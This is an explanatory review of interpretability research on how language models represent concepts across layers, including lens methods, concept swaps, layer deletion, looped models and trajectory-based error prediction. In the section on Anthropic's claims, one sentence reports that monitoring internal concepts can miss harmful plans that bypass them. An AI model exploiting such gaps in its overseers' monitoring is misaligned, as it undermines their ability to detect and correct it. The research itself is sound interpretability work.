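The boundary at 38% of depth could be a product of the lens, which may fail in earlier layers. To check, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Without using a lens, they measured how close the resulting state was to the state for each country. In the early layers, its position between the two followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of depth, it was close to one country's state or the other's, and switched abruptly between them as the proportions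 changed. This supports the boundary, at least for single words, but does not rule out that earlier layers hold concepts the lens can't find.

### Changing a concept to change the answer

A word on the list may have no effect on the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the concepts by editing the model's state. The product W J(l) gives every token its own direction at layer l. They measured how much of each of two tokens' directions a state contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if the directions are perpendicular, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap.

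Swapping the unspoken middle step in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8". The review's author repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and confirmed the core claims, but on some prompts the two kinds of swap were about equally effective, so the order may be less clear in other models.

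In a stricter test, Gurnee and colleagues estimated each concept differently, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same middle step. They then split each average into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented it from changing the lens part later in the model. The lens part is therefore a small share of the representation but has most of the effect on this kind of reasoning.

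Other tasks hardly depended on that part. When the text was in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

They then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was likely to output next. In the most extensive version, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but was almost unchanged on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text also stayed the same. Some of those that changed depended on the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper. Without the lens directions, the model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

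### What Anthropic claims, and how new the method is

Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, from neuroscience, the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), people can describe this information, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning. The researchers claim that a small set of representations in Claude has similar functions. They do not claim that the model has the brain's specialised modules or feedback loops, and they take no position on subjective experience. They also warn that monitoring these concepts is not enough to catch every harmful plan, because well-practised behaviour may bypass them.

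A common objection is that the method is not very new. It takes the idea of reading hidden states through the output matrix from the logit lens, and the idea of correcting each layer with a matrix from the tuned lens. Hernandez and colleagues had also averaged Jacobians, to model relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) had already decoded the main directions of a Jacobian into words, though with a separate Jacobian for each input. Gurnee and colleagues credit most of this earlier work and describe their lens as a refinement.

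The objection is fair about the formula, but the paper's contribution is mainly the evidence from the swaps. The review makes a similar distinction. According to it, the existence of a shared working memory is much more interesting than the lens, and there is nothing "canonical" about this way of reaching it.

### The same profile in open models

In *J-space, open models*, Elie extended the measurements to six open models. Elie, who is not a specialist in the field, describes the project as "vibe coded" and says that an AI model called Fable ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote the article, with some feedback from Elie. The data are public, but the results need independent confirmation more than most.

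In Qwen3-1.7B, the lens directions again fell into three blocks of layers: one near the input, a long one in the middle and a small one near the output. To see how long each layer's influence lasts, the project nudged a token's state at each layer and compared the effect on that token's final state with the effect on the next token's. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter as large, and only 3–6% as large in the deepest layers. In all six models, this ratio dropped sharply at 60–70% of depth.

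Some decline towards the output is unavoidable, because a nudge in a late layer has few attention layers left to carry it to other tokens. The sudden drop is more informative. If it marks the end of the middle block, as the article assumes, that block ends much earlier in these models than in Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues put the boundary at about 92% of the model's depth. The blocks may therefore come in the same order across models but at different depths.

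The project also ran two of the models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is closer to the length of a real document. The effect of a nudge in the middle layers faded faster than that of a nudge in the early layers, but more slowly than that of one in the last layers. This is evidence against the idea that the middle layers store concepts unchanged throughout a document, because a nudge there might then be expected to last longest. It doesn't refute the workspace account, since attention can go back to a concept at an earlier token without the model carrying it forward continuously.

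### When the next word is settled

The depth at which a model appears to settle on its next word depends on the lens. In the Mars example, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens still showed "color" and then "Mars". The early reading shows that the answer was predictable by then, but the model may still have been computing it.

Arithmetic shows the later steps more clearly. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answered 49. With the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top of the lens's list at about 71% of depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Over ordinary text in Sonnet 4.5, the lens's top words almost never included the model's prediction in the early layers, included it slightly more often in the middle layers, and did so much more often in the last few. Predictions of easy words can settle far sooner,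 as they did for determiners in the studies of function words.

Mudarisov and colleagues, from the University of Luxembourg and the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, compared states with one another without translating them into words. They ran six Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1,024 web passages of 256 tokens each. They saved the state of each passage's last token after every layer, then compared it with the passage's final state, its *endpoint*, and with the endpoints of the other 1,023 passages. An endpoint from another passage is a competitor if it is closer to the current state than the passage's own endpoint is.

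In all six models, a passage's state was on average closer to its own endpoint than to other passages' endpoints from the first layer onwards. But in five of the models, hundreds of individual endpoints were still closer than the passage's own through much of the model's depth, measured by straight-line distance. The number often fell earlier when measured by cosine distance.

A simple model in the paper shows how both can be true. If the endpoints point in random directions in D dimensions, and the state has a cosine of a with its own endpoint, the expected share of competitors is about

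1 − Φ(a√D)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 leaves 26% of the 1,023 endpoints as competitors, or about 267. At 0.03 about 28 remain, and at 0.05 fewer than one. A small, steady turn towards the endpoint can thus look like a sudden decision. Real endpoints are not randomly spread, however, and distributions that took their clustering into account predicted the measured numbers much better.

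Part of the early preference comes from the passage's last word. In a second sample, after the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5.8% of the endpoints from passages with a different last word were competitors, compared with 36.4% of those from passages with the same last word. Chance would be about 50%, so context already made some difference, but much less than one would infer from the 5.8% alone.

By cosine distance, some endpoints became competitors at a layer even while the total number of competitors was falling. The researchers prove that this can't happen on a straight path. Along a straight line towards a passage's own endpoint, the squared distance to another endpoint minus the squared distance to its own changes at a constant rate. This difference can't be negative at the end of the line, so if it is also not negative at some earlier point, it can't become negative in between. An endpoint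 that is not a competitor at that earlier point therefore can't become one later. The new competitors show that the path bends or doubles back on its way to the prediction.

Straight-line distance can also hide progress in direction. Suppose the endpoint has length 10. A state of length 2 with a cosine of 0.1 to the endpoint is 10 units away from it, and so is a state of length 8 with a cosine of 0.4, even though its direction is much closer to the endpoint's. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the direction improved while the distance changed little.

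These results don't identify the layer at which the next *word* is settled. Two passages can predict the same word and still have different endpoints, so a state may have many competitors after the word is settled. The number of competitors also reaches zero at the last layer by definition. Endpoints that are further apart tend to give more different predictions, but the correlation ranged from 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.25 in Mistral-7B.

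### What a lens can miss

A model can hold and use information that it is not about to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the top lens words. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. A researcher who used only the lens in the first case could wrongly conclude that the model had not worked out that the next word should be an adjective.

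Layout information can also fail to appear in the lens. When the model continued passages with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

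Another limit is that the lens has one direction per token, so a word that the tokenizer splits appears only as a fragment, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". A variant that Gurnee and colleagues built from about 12,700 whole words handles such cases better, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". All the active directions together account for at most a tenth of the variance in the hidden states.

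For a document, the most important limit is that each lens reading covers only one token. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens at any comma, even counting all the middle layers. When all 80 words in a list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only a few, so the lens was showing the category rather than a memory of the list. When a list switched to colours after eight animals, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. The model can still reach earlier words through attention, so a researcher who wants to know what it represents about an earlier part of a document has to apply the lens there too.

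## Whether the shape of the path affects what the model does

A bend in the path can show up reliably in every measurement and still have no effect on the output. Suppose two models have two-dimensional states, and in both, the later layers and the output depend only on the first coordinate. One model takes a text along the straight path (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0). The other takes it along (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 0), which turns by 157°, yet both produce the same output. Conversely, layers that change little by a geometric measure can still matter. In the pruning tests of Jiang and colleagues, skipping the layers that kept the most neighbours hurt performance more than skipping layers at random.

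The update rule also limits how the path's shape could matter. Each layer computes its output only from the current states of all tokens, so once the states after layer 20 are fixed, the path through layers 1 to 19 has no further influence on the next word. It can affect only later words, because the model stores the attention keys and values from every layer and reuses them for each new token.

### Deleting and swapping layers

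Deleting a layer means passing its input on unchanged, so the path loses one step. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also ran each pair of neighbouring layers in reverse order. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word.

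Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over many words. Swapping the last two layers was just as damaging in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Changes to the middle layers did the least damage.

Swapping layers tests the shape of the path more directly than deleting them. If two layers add (3, 0) and then (0, 4), a path from (0, 0) passes through (3, 0) on its way to (3, 4). In reverse order, it passes through (0, 4) and ends at the same point if each layer still adds the same thing. In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions, so the sum of two neighbouring steps seems to matter more there than their order. The test is imperfect because a layer's output depends on its input, so a swap also moves the endpoint.

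Deleting several layers together can do less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that can run some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by amounts that sum to 0.0247 per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 0.0081. This may be because layers correct each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found. Suppose one layer adds 3 and the next adds −2, for a total of 1. Removing the first leaves −2, an error of 3, and removing the second leaves 3, an error of 2. Removing both leaves 0, an error of 1. A chart of the damage from deleting each layer alone can therefore exaggerate the importance of a whole stretch of the path.

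*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* switched off attention to the context from a chosen layer onwards in one GPT-style model. Later cut-offs generally changed the predictions less, though this varied from token to token. A token can get no more information from the document after the cut-off, so the paper infers that attention has made most of its contribution by the later layers and the feed-forward blocks then refine the result. But a later cut-off also removes fewer attention updates, which would shrink the effect even if attention mattered equally at every layer. Switching off attention in the same number of layers at different depths would be a fairer test.

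Other kinds of transformer do not always tolerate a changed path. According to *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), models that make predictions from tables also depend heavily on their early layers, but swapping layers hurt them considerably more than it hurt language models. In most of the protein models in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping an early layer changed the later computation much more than skipping a late one did. The exception was ESM3, where skipping layers in the first half had fairly small effects.

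### Four stages of inference

From these results and several others, Lad and colleagues proposed that decoders work in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join pieces of words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for a word's sense improve, but the logit lens is still undecided |
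| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unwanted candidates | Neurons that suppress particular words dominate the last layers |

This is a hypothesis, and it isn't fully independent of geometry, because it was partly motivated by the observation that neighbouring layers form blocks in which the representations are similar.

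The stages overlap with the geometric phases, but their boundaries differ. In most of the 32-layer models that Cheng and colleagues measured, the high-dimensional phase ran from about 20% to 60% of depth. It covers much of feature engineering and the start of prediction ensembling, but it neither begins nor ends at the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues see the main change. The first boundary fits better, since the early mixing of information between tokens takes up the first 20% of the layers in the three-phase account of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, as *ShishuLM* (2025) summarises it. The last stage also matches a change in the path, since the feed-forward outputs grow there and so do the path's steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

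Even if boundaries in the path's geometry matched boundaries between the stages of processing, that would be weak evidence that the shape affects what the model does. The studies used different models, and rough positions such as early, middle or late could easily match by chance. A better test is to find models with a different geometry and check whether they still go through the same stages.

### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

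Looped models provide such a test. They pass the text through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of them: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping.

The stages generally repeated within every loop. Probes could best identify the right answer to a science question from the middle of a loop, and the logit lens worked best towards the end. In Ouro, the first layers of each later loop turned the state from a next-word prediction back into something less like one. Ouro and Parcae learned this organisation in their original training, without copying it from an ordinary model.

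These models did not consistently show the compression that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in ordinary decoders, so a middle stage with useful representations doesn't require a compression valley. Compression may matter more for how attention mixes tokens. Huginn, which rescales the residual stream at every layer and so suppresses massive activations, had a mixing pattern unlike that of any known ordinary model. Removing the feed-forward block that creates massive activations also changed the stages. The geometry and the stages are therefore linked, but one is not a simple proxy for the other.

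Because looped models reuse their weights, their paths can have attractors in the strict sense. In three of the four, each layer's state settled at its own fixed point, so the path became a closed circuit that the model retraced in every loop. Ouro kept drifting. A one-dimensional version shows what makes the difference:

x(t+1) = ρ x(t) + e

Here x(t) is the state after t loops, e is the text's embedding, which the model adds in every loop, and ρ is the share of the old state that it keeps. With e = 3 and ρ = 0.25, a state that starts at 0 moves to 3, 3.75 and 3.94, and settles at 4. With e = 3 and ρ = 1, it moves to 3, 6 and 9 and never settles. A text with e = 6 and ρ = 0.25 would settle at 8, so states can settle without erasing the differences between texts.

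Blayney and colleagues then trained small Parcae models, with about 140 million parameters and different values of ρ. Training used 8 loops on average and never more than 16. When they ran the models for up to 128 loops, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept its stages and predicted text consistently well. With ρ = 1, the states kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse beyond the range used in training.

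This is the best evidence so far that the shape of the path affects performance, because the experimenters set the shape directly. However, ρ also determines how much the model retains from one loop to the next, so the experiment changed more than the shape. In addition, the harm appeared only at depths the model had never trained for, which an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers never reaches.

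### Predicting errors from the path

If the shape of the path affected correctness, its length or curvature should reveal mistakes. *Truth as a Trajectory* tested this on multiple-choice benchmarks by running a model on each question followed by each candidate answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, step length was the best of the simple measures, but it did not consistently match the accuracy of the model's own answers. The simple measures were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B.

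The researchers then trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order, on the vectors that every layer adds to every token. They trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on eight others. The main baseline was a linear probe on the middle layer. These are the average accuracies on the other eight datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, after training on hard or easy school science questions:

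| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge (hard) | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, linear probe | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Middle layer, LSTM over all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| All layers, last token only | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All steps, in no particular order | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| All steps, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| All hidden states, in order | 83.6% | 76.6% |

When given only the middle layer, the LSTM did no better than the probe, so the gain comes from having several layers and not from a more powerful classifier. The order of the layers also helped. Whichever of eight datasets it was trained on, the full method transferred better than the probe, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. On new examples from the training dataset, it beat the probe in only five of the eight cases.

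The results don't consistently support the paper's argument that steps are better than hidden states because they leave out the fixed content of the words. Hidden states did better after training on either set of science questions, while steps did better after training on OpenBookQA (76.8% against 69.9%).

More importantly, the LSTM receives much more information than the path's shape. A step vector records what a layer added to the state as well as how far it moved it, so the classifier may be recognising content that appears at different depths. The simple measures, which contain only shape, failed. *Truth as a Trajectory* appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 with a more modest abstract, which replaced the preprint's "geometric invariants" with "structural patterns".

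Testing on new datasets is the study's main protection against cues from wording. A second check used one collection of toxic text for training and another, ToxiGen, in which the toxicity is implicit, for testing. The method beat the probe in all four models, with 84.2% against 79.6% on Llama. The study is weaker at ruling out cues from length, because the LSTM receives one vector per token and layer and can therefore distinguish long answers from short ones, and the benchmarks do not match the candidate answers for length.

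The classifier's result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also needs checking. The classifier scored 96.9% after training on ARC-Challenge but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Without BoolQ, its lead over the probe on the other datasets falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Mir (2025), in *The Geometry of Truth*, makes a stronger claim, but the evidence for it is weaker. Mir tested the smallest GPT-2 on a mix of answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and synthetic pairs of statements, such as a pair that dates the French Revolution to 1789 in one statement and 1812 in the other. The synthetic pairs control well for length and wording, but the TruthfulQA answers do not. Mir reports an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting false statements. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between several sampled answers, scored 0.85, and a probe on the final layer scored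 0.78.

By ordinary measures, the paths of true and false statements had the same shape, with an average step length of 0.263 and an average cosine between successive steps of 0.342. They differed in "alignment with truth", the cosine between each layer's state and an embedding from another model. But Mir defines that embedding as a representation of the statement being tested, whether or not it is true. Mir used the true and false labels to train projections that bring the two vectors together for true statements and push them apart for false ones. The alignment is therefore the score of a trained classifier, and the difference between true and false statements is weak evidence of how GPT-2 itself processes a falsehood.

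The score of 0.92 is also doubtful, because Mir reports a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73 when describing the training. Some of the analyses probably include training data, since one covers 500 statements and Mir held back only 200 of the 1,000 from training. Mir also claims an accuracy above 85% on questions from other domains but gives no details of the test.

### Removing a concept at different depths

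A more targeted intervention removes one concept from the path and leaves the rest. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry, an independent researcher, tested this on 17 concepts, including negation, sentiment and deception, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, split into a group that expressed the concept and a group that didn't. At every layer, Henry defined the concept's direction as the difference between the two groups' average last-token states. Henry removed this direction from the states, as in amnesic probing, and measured how far apart the groups still were at the last layer, relative to the spread within them.

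Removing a concept was often more effective at a later layer than at the layer where it separates best. In 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, removal just past the region around this peak reduced the final separation more than removal at the peak itself. Henry's blog post *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (2026) gives the example of negation in GPT-2 XL, where removal at the peak left 59% of the separation and removal at the later layer left 31%.

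Henry first took this to mean that the later layer is special because the concept's direction has stopped turning there. But removing the concept late also leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Henry compared the chosen layers with others at similar depths. The chosen layers outperformed the others in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), no better than chance. The revised paper attributes the advantage mainly to depth. The blog post, published four weeks after the revision, still calls the later layer the concept's "address".

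All these figures measure separation inside the model, not changes in what it writes. A companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), mentions a small test of behaviour. Removing the concept directions had a specific effect on next-word predictions in 27 of 28 models, but removing them at the peak had no more effect than removing them at a matched control layer. The directions therefore affect the output, but there is no behavioural evidence yet that the peak matters more than other layers.

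The turning of concept directions across layers is well documented. A concept's directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine of only 0.285. Two estimates made at the same layer from separate halves of the sentences had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven models. Estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Removing the early direction would take away only 8% (0.285²) of the squared length of a component along the late one. Researchers who apply one fixed direction at every layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a concept matters only where they estimated the direction.

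Removing a concept at several layers can remove less of it than removing it at the best single layer. This happened in all 26 cases on Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, as measured by the reduction in final separation. On Qwen2.5-7B, removal at several layers reduced the separation more in 13 of 16 cases. Henry notes that an early removal shifts the states, so directions estimated beforehand may no longer fit the later layers.

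### A patching test for whole documents

None of these experiments shows at which depth a document's topic or format starts to control the output, but activation patching could. The experimenter runs the model on two documents, copies hidden states from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and lets the model continue writing. Pochinkov and colleagues did something similar with a single blank-line token and one pair of topics. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) patched attention keys and found that intermediate representations of the context control which tokens later layers attend to.

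Copying the states of *all* tokens at any layer makes the next word the donor's, because the copied states determine everything above that layer. The text after that word is the informative part. If the swap happens after layer 12 of 32, each new token attends to the recipient's stored keys and values in layers 1 to 12 and the donor's in layers 13 to 32. The two documents then have competing effects on the text, and moving the swap up or down changes which layers use each document's keys and values.

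The experiment could run as follows:

1. Write texts on two topics, such as onion soup and bicycle repair, each as a numbered list and as plain prose. Give them all the same number of tokens and the same last sentence.
2. Choose a donor and a recipient that differ only in topic or only in format. Swap the states after each layer in turn, fix the first new word, and let the model write another 100 tokens.
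3. Have readers who don't know the condition judge the topic and format of each continuation.
4. Repeat this with a donor that has the same topic and format as the recipient but different wording, to see how much the swap itself disrupts the writing.

Suppose swaps up to layer 20 give the continuation the donor's topic, and later swaps leave it with the recipient's, but for format the change comes at layer 10. New tokens would then be taking the topic mainly from around layer 20 and the format from around layer 10, though either property could have been readable at earlier layers. With many pairs of documents, the experimenter could also check whether the switch from the donor's property to the recipient's comes at a later layer for pairs whose paths diverge later.

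A variant would test the shape directly. After the model has read a document, the experimenter replaces the stored states from layers 11 to 19 with evenly spaced points on the straight line between the states at layers 10 and 20, recomputes their keys and values, and leaves all other layers unchanged. This can affect only the words after the next one. If straightening the path changes those words no more than random shifts of the same size do, the bends in those layers had no special effect on what the model wrote.
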